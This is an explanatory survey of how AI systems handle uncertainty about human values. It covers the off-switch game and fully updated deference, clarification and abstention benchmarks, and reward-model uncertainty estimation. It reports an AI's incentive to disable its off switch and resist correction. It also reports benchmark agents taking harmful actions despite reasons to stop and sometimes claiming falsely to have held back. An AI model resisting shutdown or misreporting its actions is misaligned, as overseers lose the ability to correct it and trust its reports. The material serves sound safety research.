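An agent in an assistance game becomes more certain as it learns, so its incentive to defer fades. In the off-switch game with a rational person, reducing the standard deviation from 3 to 0.5 reduces this incentive, Δ, from 0.76 to 0.004. People want this up to a point, since an assistant that has looked after the same folder for a year should not need to ask about every file.

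Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that this makes uncertainty a poor basis for an off switch, a problem they call fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off.

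The programmer's reaction is strong evidence against blue paperclips. If the AI's only alternative is to guess between the other two, letting the programmer take over looks best, because people will pursue what they want. But the AI may also be able to block the switch, find out which of the two people prefer, and make that. If it can learn this with little effort and is more capable than the people it serves, it will expect to do better this way. It has a reason to resist even before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn.

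Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their original paper. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. They write that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide whether to act.

In the table above, with a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 3 and a noisy person, waiting is worth about 1.60, compared with 1 for acting at once. A robot that could learn U exactly before deciding would expect 1.76. It would prefer to disable the switch and investigate if doing so reduced that expected value by less than 0.16, even though it is quite uncertain and the person's judgment is useful to it.

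How much a robot's refusal to shut down matters depends on what the robot would end up believing about the person's reward. If it would learn the true reward, refusing a mistaken order to shut down would serve the person's interests. But the true reward may not be among the possibilities the robot considers, in which case it could refuse an order that was correct.

An agent can be uncertain about one part of people's values and entirely closed to correction about another. Astral Codex Ten gives the extreme example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to ask. Once it learns that the answer is red, it has no more reason to listen, and it never counted people's objection to paperclips in general as evidence.

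According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell argues that an AI that starts from a weak prior and learns gradually would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. He also rejects the complaint that assistance games only move the problem from writing down human values to writing down a rule for learning them. He argues that writing the rule is real progress, just as a programmer asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number makes real progress by writing an algorithm and proving it correct.

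Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, so such a rule is progress towards an AI that does the right thing unsupervised. But he objects that it does not help with shutdown. People need the off switch only if the rule is wrong, and in that case the AI will learn the wrong values and resist correction, just as it would with a fixed wrong reward.

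Another reply is that the objection is about bad priors. If the prior gave some probability to people's true values and the agent learned accurately, the conflict would disappear. But designers would then have to specify such a prior. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes that assistance games essentially replace the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. Neth suspects that specifying the prior is just as hard.

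Another defence is that an agent may be a long way from learning human values completely. A new request can raise a question about values that earlier evidence does not answer, and people's preferences can change. As long as the agent represents these doubts accurately, it keeps a reason to ask. This argument seems good when applied to assistants that handle everyday tasks, where the user could often supply the missing information in a sentence. It is weaker for a very capable agent that can learn what it needs without giving anyone the chance to stop it.

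The average-reward result also gives reason to expect fully updated deference. An agent that has learned everything it can may still be uncertain, but it can do no better than maximise the average of the rewards it still considers possible. From then on, it behaves as if it had a single known reward. An agent trained on a point estimate is in a similar position from the start, but without having done the learning.

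*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents cases in which errors in the programmed reward function remove an agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. The same error about human values can therefore distort the agent's judgment and disable the safeguard against it. Carey argues that shutdown should not require the entire prior and reward model to be right, and should depend instead on, for example, one small module that developers have checked. But he finds difficulties with simple ways of building this into an agent that learns people's values.

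## What trained assistants do when a request is unclear

An agent that handles uncertainty well asks a question when the answer could change what it does and the likely mistake would be worse than the interruption. Developers don't usually program this rule into an assistant. How often it asks depends largely on what its training rewarded, and people who judge one reply at a time have reasons to score questions lower.

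### Why raters favour a confident guess

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which annotators read a conversation and rank several candidates for the assistant's next reply. A direct answer is already complete when they read it, but the value of a clarifying question depends on the rest of the conversation, which they never see. Zhang and colleagues speculate that annotators therefore prefer complete answers that presume too much.

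Annotators judged about 56% of the questions in a dataset of real Google searches to be ambiguous. The ambiguous questions in the test set had an average of 3.7 accepted answers each.

In the shared folder example, there was a 90% chance that the group wanted the old files deleted, but asking first was worth 8.3 on average and deleting only 5. Suppose ten raters compare a reply that deletes the files with one that asks first. Nine want the files gone and prefer the first reply, while the tenth would lose some drafts and prefers the second. The Bradley–Terry reward gap that best fits these preferences is ln(9/1), or about 2.2. If β is 0.1 and the two replies started out equally likely, the trained policy deletes about 3.5 billion times as often as it asks.

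This is partly the same error as in the college-aid example. Skipping the question leaves nine raters better off by 1 each and the tenth worse off by 42, but each rater gets one vote. Rating single replies can make the error worse. A paid rater who doesn't own the folder loses nothing when the drafts disappear, and may vote for deletion because it looks more helpful. The wrong guess then harms a later user, and that harm never enters the data.

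### Reward models and stated confidence

If raters prefer confident answers, reward models may learn to score them higher. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by adding a confidence score out of 10 to the answers in RewardBench. They chose the scores at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so the scores were unrelated to the quality of the answers.

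The table gives results for ArmoRM, a reward model, and for the implicit reward of Tulu 2 DPO, a language model.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair: prefers the worse answer | 8% | 25% |
| Worse answer has high confidence, better answer has low: prefers the worse answer | 59% | 36% |
| Two copies of the better answer: prefers the high-confidence copy | 97% | 60% |
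| Two copies of the worse answer: prefers the high-confidence copy | 87% | 59% |

A meaningless number was often enough to reverse ArmoRM's ranking. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2 DPO.

It is less clear how much of this bias reaches the trained assistant. Leng and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. They tested each model on six sets of questions with two styles of prompt, which gives 24 comparisons. They write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but expected calibration error rose in 11 comparisons and fell in 13.

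A second experiment, in which some training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, gives clearer evidence. PPO with the original reward model raised calibration error in 15 of the 24 comparisons. Leng and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward model they had adjusted to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. Calibration error was lower than with the original reward model in all 24 comparisons. For Llama 3 answering common-sense questions directly, it was 0.12 instead of 0.22.

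Because both runs used the same prompts, the reward model likely caused the difference. But the experiment measured confidence about questions with known answers, so it doesn't show whether an assistant also becomes too sure of what a user wants.

### Long tasks with missing details

In conversation, a user can correct a wrong guess in the next message, but an agent working alone may build on one for an hour. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LHAW* by removing information from long tasks that agents could otherwise do reasonably well. The missing information could be the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file location, or background knowledge.

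The researchers ran agents on each altered task to see whether the missing detail mattered. They classed the gap as critical if agents always failed without the detail, and benign if agents reliably worked it out. The final set has 285 altered tasks from three existing benchmarks. Each agent tried them with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user, which had access to the original task and answered only questions about the missing details.

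The table covers two of the benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests software tool use, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Asked, tool use | Success without → with asking | Asked, code repair | Success without → with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
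| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

(Elsewhere, Pu and colleagues give 77% instead of 72% for Gemini 3 Pro on tool use with asking.)

On the original tool-use tasks, these models succeeded 87% to 100% of the time, partly because Pu and colleagues had selected tasks that three of the models could do. So asking recovered much of the loss but rarely all of it. On the third benchmark, a simulated software company, the tool raised each model's score by only 4 to 7 points.

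GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking, or tied for the most, in the two benchmarks shown, but it also asked when it had little need to. A fifth of the tool-use tasks had benign gaps, and GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of all trials, so it must have asked in more than four-fifths of the trials with benign gaps. A language model reviewed the trials that contained questions and flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's trials, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 12% for Gemini 3 Pro.

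The Gemini models had the opposite problem of asking too little. The reviewer flagged this in 31% of Flash's trials and 27% of Pro's, though the rates for the other models were only slightly lower, at 21% to 25%. The difference is clearer in code repair, where Flash never asked and Pro asked in 12% of trials. Sonnet 4.5 asked just as rarely there and still had the highest success rate without the tool, so asking rarely is not always a mistake.

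The agents did ask less when interrupting the user would be more disruptive. Pu and colleagues added a note to Sonnet 4.5's instructions that described the user either as waiting for questions in a live session or as a busy executive. Over 300 trials, the model asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The gain in partial progress on the tasks fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. The model also asked less when the missing detail was less important. Weighing the value of information would lead to roughly this pattern, although nobody checked whether the model asked the right number of questions.

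The way a detail is left out also seems to matter. Pu and colleagues report that agents often made confident, wrong assumptions when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file". Deleting the detail entirely could make the gap easier to notice.

AI research assistants guess in a way that is harder to spot. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. They first looked at how three junior researchers had reworded their questions after an unsatisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information missing from the first. The junior researchers most often added the scope, such as a period or place (45% of the 176 cases). In a third of the 176, they added a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

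Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents, one built on GPT-5.4. When a question left out even one key detail, such as its scope, the agents' reports met the original need significantly less well. However, in the two agents whose citations they could check, the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before. The reports were well sourced, so checking the citations would not have revealed that the reports answered a somewhat different question.

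When questions were vaguer, the agents' searches relied less on the user's words and more on terms that appeared neither in the question nor in anything the agents had retrieved. Wen and colleagues attribute these terms to assumptions learned in training, which may be where the agents' guesses came from. The agents often failed to notice that details were missing, and when they did notice, they often went ahead without asking.

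### Knowing when not to act

An agent could do well on tests like these by asking about everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by testing agents on paired versions of each task. In one version, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other version has a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a broken tool. The agent passes this version if it refuses or asks for clarification without first taking the action in question.

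The 263 pairs are set in 42 simulated environments. An agent that always acts scores zero on them, as does one that always refuses, and random choice scores at most 25%. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, each in one of four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model context and tools and carries out its actions.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the cases where it should act and stopped in 65.4% of those where it should stop. Opus scored 76.5% and 79.0% on the same measures and was the only model that was better at stopping than at acting.

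Some of the eight types of problem are much closer to an unclear request than others. When an instruction had several possible meanings, the best score was 53.3%, from GLM-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.3%. Models did far better when they lacked a necessary tool, with Gemini scoring 96.7%. An agent can see that a tool is missing, but it can still carry on with an ambiguous instruction.

The stakes made little difference. About half the tasks asked the agent to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest asked only for information. Models correctly stopped in 58.5% of the first group and 61.8% of the second. An agent that considered the harm a wrong action could do would be noticeably more careful before changing anything.

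Failures also differed in how much harm they could do. Of all the runs where the agent should have stopped:

- 59.9% were correct.
- In 17.8%, the agent did nothing harmful but didn't explain the problem either.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead as if nothing were wrong.
- In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have held back.

Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three others tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money.

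In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, the assistant received that reason in a tool's output and continued anyway in 74% of failed runs.

Later models in the Claude and Gemini families stopped correctly more often than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while later models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at stopping. The Gemini improvement may partly reflect size, because the earlier model, 3 Flash, is smaller than the later one, 3.1 Pro. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models are unreliable.

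### Constraints that nobody mentioned

People often don't tell an agent what it must not do, perhaps because they don't think of it or assume it is obvious. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope with this and other gaps. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 practical tasks, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3), each in four harnesses, with three attempts per version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

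| Version | Completed the task | Respected the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. The compliance figure is easy to misread because Huang and colleagues always scored compliance against the constraints in the complete version, even if the agent had never seen them. In one scheduling task, the complete version forbids access to certain profiles. The version with missing constraints omits this rule, but opening one of those profiles still counts as a violation.

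The 4.7% therefore reflects how often the work crossed a line that the user cared about but hadn't mentioned. A new employee with the same instructions might well have crossed it too. The figure isn't evidence that agents disobey instructions, since they followed clear rules in 98.7% of runs. The ambiguous version is a fairer test of judgment because the agent could see that some restriction existed. Compliance in that version was 46.6%.

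The completion figures should be read with similar care, because nobody answered the agents' questions. An agent that sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted was counted as not having finished, which partly explains why completion fell so far when the goal was unclear.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies to the models' questions would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the user would supply everything missing. With the goal missing, completion rose from 13.8% to an estimated 38.0%, still about half the rate for the complete task. With constraints missing, success on both measures rose only from zero to an estimated 3.2%.

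The second estimate is so low because agents hardly ever asked about constraints. No run with missing constraints succeeded, and agents succeeded in about three-quarters of runs on the complete tasks, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in only about 4% of runs. An agent can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing, whereas a missing goal soon leaves it stuck and gives it a reason to ask.

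How well a model did on tasks with full information was a poor guide to how well it did on unclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with full information but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models across the six unclear versions. The models' average ranking was the same after adjusting for replies, so unanswered questions don't explain this result.

### Moral verdicts that change with the wording

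In most of these tests, the missing detail had a correct answer that the user could have supplied. Requests for moral advice involve uncertainty about values more directly. An assistant with a settled view of a dispute should give the same verdict however someone words it. Otherwise, it should say that it has no settled view.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all of which are now old. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or give no verdict. Another model rewrote the posts in ways meant to leave the conflict itself unchanged, and some tests changed only the instructions.

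| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added persuasion, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

For comparison, the models gave inconsistent answers on about 8% of posts when van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked the same question three times. Trivial edits therefore had no clear effect, but changing the point of view did, even though this mostly meant retelling the story in the third person or without the forum's jargon. When rewriting a post changed a model's answer, more than half the time the change was in whether the narrator was to blame at all.

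In one post, a man describes questioning his girlfriend's request for a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three blamed him when his closing question about whether he was wrong was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The change in judgment may be reasonable, since the new sentence gives information about his attitude. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even a change in point of view can alter morally relevant details.

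The last row of the table probably overstates the instability. Without an instruction to give a verdict, models replied with general advice, which another model then had to sort into the five categories. Two people doing the same sorting agreed only 66% of the time. The test also showed that an instruction to judge can hide a model's tendency to withhold judgment. On the original posts, 21% of the free-form replies gave no verdict. With structured instructions, this fell to 2% or less, even though the forum's labels include one for needing more information.

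The more a model's verdict varied when it saw the same post several times, the more likely the verdict was to change when the post was rewritten. A user who asks once sees none of this variation, and the wording of the reply can mislead them about how stable the verdict is. Retelling posts in the third person changed more verdicts than any other rewrite, but it also made the explanations slightly more confident.

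Tests of newer models are less alarming but don't repeat the most important comparison. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave ten pairs of paraphrased dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the pairs. That is about the rate you would expect from older models' results on trivial edits, and ten pairs are too few to detect a modest improvement.

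A much larger study, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. It asked about 20 dilemmas in many logically equivalent ways and collected 1.35 million answers. The form of the question biased the answers in every set-up. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when that meant answering "yes" to "do you approve?" than when it meant answering "no" to "do you oppose?".

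Huang found that the models had fairly stable opinions despite these biases. When models rated each option on a scale, their positions changed little with the wording and broadly matched their free-text decisions. A verdict can therefore change because of the answer format even when the model has a settled view. Neither Madur nor Huang varied the narrator's point of view, so their results don't show whether newer models are still sensitive to it.

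A model can give stable verdicts and still accept the user's framing of a situation. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on moral arguments that the model scored itself. After training, its answers were more direct, and its verdicts stayed the same when the material appeared in a different order. But a separate judge found that it accepted the user's framing 4.3 points more often. It also sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (45% of cases before training and 44% after).

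### How far reward training explains this

These benchmarks can't establish that assistants guess because their training reduced people's wishes to a single number. They tested finished products that had gone through several kinds of training, and none compared two versions of an assistant that differed only in whether the reward included a measure of uncertainty. An assistant might also guess because it fails to detect that a request is unclear, or because the text it first learned from contains few clarifying questions.

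Two controlled experiments come closer. Leng and colleagues found that using a different reward model improved calibration in every case. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on two kinds of preference label. One kind judged the first reply alone, and the other judged whether simulated users got the right answer after replying to any question the model asked. Training on the second kind improved a standard accuracy measure by 4–5%.

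Both experiments suggest that what developers reward affects how an assistant handles doubt, but both kept the reward as a single number. Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward model still gave each answer one score, and the labels in the other experiment still recorded only which reply was better. A single number can therefore reward good questions and honest doubt if the judgments behind it favor them. The evidence so far counts more against rating isolated replies than against scalar rewards.

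GPT-5.2, a leading assistant, asked questions in 97% of trials on one benchmark. This also conflicts with the simple explanation that reward training always favours guessing.

The harness also affects how often an agent asks for clarification. In AM-Bench, agents asked in 26.6% of the unclear runs in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Average rates varied more between harnesses than between models, mostly because of NullClaw. Each model's training was the same in every harness, so training alone can't account for how often an agent asks. But the harness doesn't explain every difference. In AgentAbstain, closed-source models stopped in 62.4% of the cases where they should have, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in 53.1%. The two groups ran in different harnesses, but the gap remained when Liu and colleagues swapped the harnesses of four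 models.

Telling an assistant to ask more is not enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models given this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. In the folder example, an assistant that is rightly 99% sure the group wants the files deleted loses about 0.6 on average by asking. The loss is small, but a user who is asked about every file may stop reading the questions and miss the one that matters.

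## Measuring how unsure a reward model is

A reward model needs a second output, u, to estimate how far off its score may be because of limited data. Most methods calculate u by finding how much the score could change while the model still fits its training comparisons about equally well.

### Ensembles and dropout

The most common method uses an ensemble of several reward models trained separately on the same comparisons. Each model scores the answer. The average of the scores is the reward, and their standard deviation is u. If five models give 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, the reward is 2.0 and u is about 0.16. If they give −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5, the reward is still 2.0 but u is about 2.5.

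The ensemble's members differ because they start from different random weights, or are trained on the comparisons in a different order or on different random samples of them. For answers similar to those in the comparisons, the training data largely determines the score, so the members should agree. For unfamiliar answers, the score depends more on those random choices. The spread between the members' scores therefore captures epistemic uncertainty. It doesn't capture disagreement between people, since training on thousands of evenly split judgments should lead every member to score the two answers about the same.

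In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) measure both the variation in human ratings and the reward models' lack of knowledge. Each of their three models outputs a mean and a spread for the ratings, and the largest difference between the models' scores indicates lack of knowledge.

Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so one member may score every answer several points higher than another even though the two agree on every comparison. This offset would inflate u. *RewardUQ* describes a standard remedy, a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

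An ensemble of full models multiplies the computation needed for training and scoring by the number of members, so many developers use versions that share most of the network. In a head ensemble, one frozen language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and many small networks ("heads") each turn that list into a score. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads and penalised each for moving far from its own random starting weights, which keeps the heads different from one another. The spread of their scores captures doubt about how to turn the embedding into a score, but not doubt about the embedding itself. The same limit applies to the ten output layers that Banerjee and colleagues trained.

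Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are small sets of extra weights that adjust a frozen network throughout its layers. The members of an adapter ensemble can therefore learn different features, even though they start from the same pretrained network. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work in which adapter ensembles helped best-of-n selection about as much as full ensembles did, while last-layer ensembles helped little.

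Dropout needs only one trained model. During training, it randomly switches off some of the network's units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off afterwards. If they leave it on and score the same answer 20 times, different units are switched off each time, and the spread of the 20 scores serves as u. This spread roughly approximates epistemic uncertainty, but it also depends on the dropout rate the developers chose.

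### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head calculates u with a formula instead of comparing several scores. A frozen language model turns the prompt and answer into an embedding z, and the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in z. Ordinary training keeps only the best weights. The Bayesian version keeps a bell-shaped distribution over plausible weights, whose width comes from the curvature of the loss. This is the same quantity that gave the ten-person survey a standard error of 0.69. The result is

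u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, the sum runs over the training comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of a prior that favours small weights. H measures how much the compared answers differed in each feature or combination of features. Its inverse is large where they hardly differed, so uncertainty is large for an answer with features that the comparisons barely tested.

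Suppose there are only two features, politeness and deleting files. In 99 comparisons, the answers differ by one unit in politeness and not at all in deletion, and λ is 1. The diagonal entries of H are then 100 for politeness and 1 for deletion. An answer with one unit of politeness and no deletion has u = √(1/100) = 0.1, while one with a unit of deletion and no politeness has u = 1. Another 900 such comparisons would lower u for the polite answer to about 0.03 and leave it at 1 for the answer that deletes files.

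Thousands of comparisons in which both answers delete files would not reduce the uncertainty about deletion either. H depends on differences within pairs, and nobody comparing these answers would have to choose between deleting and not deleting.

H also ignores which answer won. Ten unanimous judgments reduce u exactly as much as ten evenly split ones, so the formula measures the amount of relevant evidence and not disagreement. (The full calculation gives more weight to pairs whose scores are close. *RewardUQ* omits these weights, as some earlier work did, because they change whenever the model does.)

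According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), this method takes one pass through the network plus a calculation that grows with the square of the embedding's length. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, that calculation takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than it takes to run a network with billions of weights.

Its main weakness is that it relies on the embedding. If the language model represents deleting a folder almost the same way as tidying one, u will be small even if raters never saw a deletion. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues address this by applying the same kind of approximation to adapter weights throughout the network. When they used the resulting uncertainty estimates to lower scores in best-of-n selection, the reduction grew with n, as expected if choosing from more answers favours ones unlike the training data.

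*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a newer alternative, which trains one model to output a confidence score along with each preference probability.

### Confident and unconfident verdicts

Developers can use an answer's score r and uncertainty u to give it an interval from r − k·u to r + k·u, where a larger k makes the interval wider. *RewardUQ* calls the ranking of two answers "confident" if their intervals do not overlap and "unconfident" if they do.

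Suppose archiving the old files scores 2, deleting them scores 1, and k is 2.

| Doubt about each score | Archive | Delete | Chance that people prefer archiving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 55% to 86% | confident |
| 0.4 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 35% to 93% | unconfident |

The scores alone give a 73% chance in both rows. The lower end of each range uses archiving's lowest plausible score and deletion's highest, and the upper end uses archiving's highest and deletion's lowest. A verdict counts as confident if and only if the whole range is on one side of 50%.

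This test can be too cautious when two answers are alike, because their scores share much of the same error, which cancels out when the scores are compared. In the two-feature example, if two answers both delete files but one is a unit more polite, the uncertainty in each score is about 1, so intervals with k = 2 would overlap unless the scores were about four points apart. But applying the formula to the difference between the answers' embeddings gives an uncertainty of only 0.1 in the gap between their scores. The uncertainty in the gap is more useful for choosing between two answers.

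### How the methods compare

Researchers at ETH Zurich released *RewardUQ* in February 2026 to compare four of these methods under the same conditions: head ensembles, adapter ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. They tuned the settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons, and also trained on datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000. They ran all the final tests on RewardBench.

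The researchers built each reward model from one of two families of language models. Qwen 3 is a general-purpose family with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a set of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, which its developers had already tuned to predict rewards using about 26 million preference pairs. Adapter ensembles and dropout take more compute to train, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

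The main measure rewards confident verdicts that are right and penalises confident verdicts that are wrong. If w is the share of all verdicts that are right, and CT and CF are the shares that are confident and true or confident and false, the score is

CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

A model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.40 if it is confident about everything, 0.58 if it is confident about three-quarters of its correct verdicts and one-quarter of its mistakes, and zero if it is never confident. The zero score matters because the study's calibration measure for the bounds adds a penalty only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so uselessly wide intervals would pass.

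The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the head ensemble on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Models already tuned for reward prediction did better, especially with the two methods that keep the language model frozen. With general-purpose starting models, these two methods did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features. *RewardUQ* notes that most earlier studies used general-purpose starting models and could probably have got better results from tuned ones.

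Part of this advantage may come from more data. The tuned models had already learned from roughly 100 to 400 times as many comparisons as the new datasets contained. The Bayesian head's formula also counts only the new comparisons, so its u leaves out most of the preference data behind the score.

Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, the share of confident correct verdicts rose faster than the share of confident mistakes fell. Calibration was reasonable overall, with expected calibration error typically below 0.10. One exception was the head ensemble built on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model, whose bounds became much less reliable.

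Pan and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates differently. They trained models to predict numerical ratings and, for each method, kept the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The table gives the average squared error on that half.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate (random half) | 0.61 | 1.48 | 0.17 |
| Dropout | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
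| Ensemble | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Basic conformal intervals | 0.54 | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

Every method did better than choosing at random, but their ranking differed between datasets. The ensemble's error was half that of dropout on UltraFeedback but about 50% higher than dropout's on PKU-SafeRLHF. The methods also made different predictions, so a low error can reflect better predictions as well as better estimates of which predictions to trust.

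Conformal prediction uses ratings held back from training to set the width of its intervals, here wide enough to cover at least 90% of those ratings. The best method in the table combines this with a model that predicts the whole range of likely ratings. Its intervals cover both disagreement and lack of knowledge without separating them. The 90% guarantee holds only for new answers that resemble those whose ratings were held back, and a policy's answers resemble them less as training continues.

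Both comparisons have the same gap. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies on its estimates, and studied them separately because reinforcement learning adds many other influences on the result. But RewardBench consists of ready-made answers, while training pushes a policy toward answers that score highly. An estimate that works on RewardBench may miss the errors in the answers a policy reaches during training.

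### Twenty-five models that agreed until it mattered

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) examined this directly in an earlier experiment. The researchers trained T5 language models from scratch, five at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and which part of the training text they saw. The researchers then turned each one into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, for 25 reward models per task and size. These models are now old and small, but few later studies have repeated the costly step of varying the pretraining.

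The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, their accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 26% of the time if they did not.

The reward models also overrated the summaries they picked. An average summary scored 0.67. The best of 64 scored 2.88 according to the model that picked it, 2.63 according to models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 according to models from other runs. Models from the same pretraining run shared part of the overestimate, so comparing only those models would have hidden that part. During reinforcement learning, agreement between the reward models fell further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

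Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models at a time, either all from one pretraining run or each from a different run. They used a larger reward model, trained on the same data, to evaluate the results. When they selected the highest-scoring of 64 summaries, it beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from one run and 90.0% with five from different runs. These ensembles averaged the five scores, and subtracting the standard deviation from the average made little difference.

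The benefit was larger in reinforcement learning. The table shows the judge's average score for a dialogue assistant trained against the smallest reward models.

| Strength of KL penalty (β) | Single model | Five from one run | Five from different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

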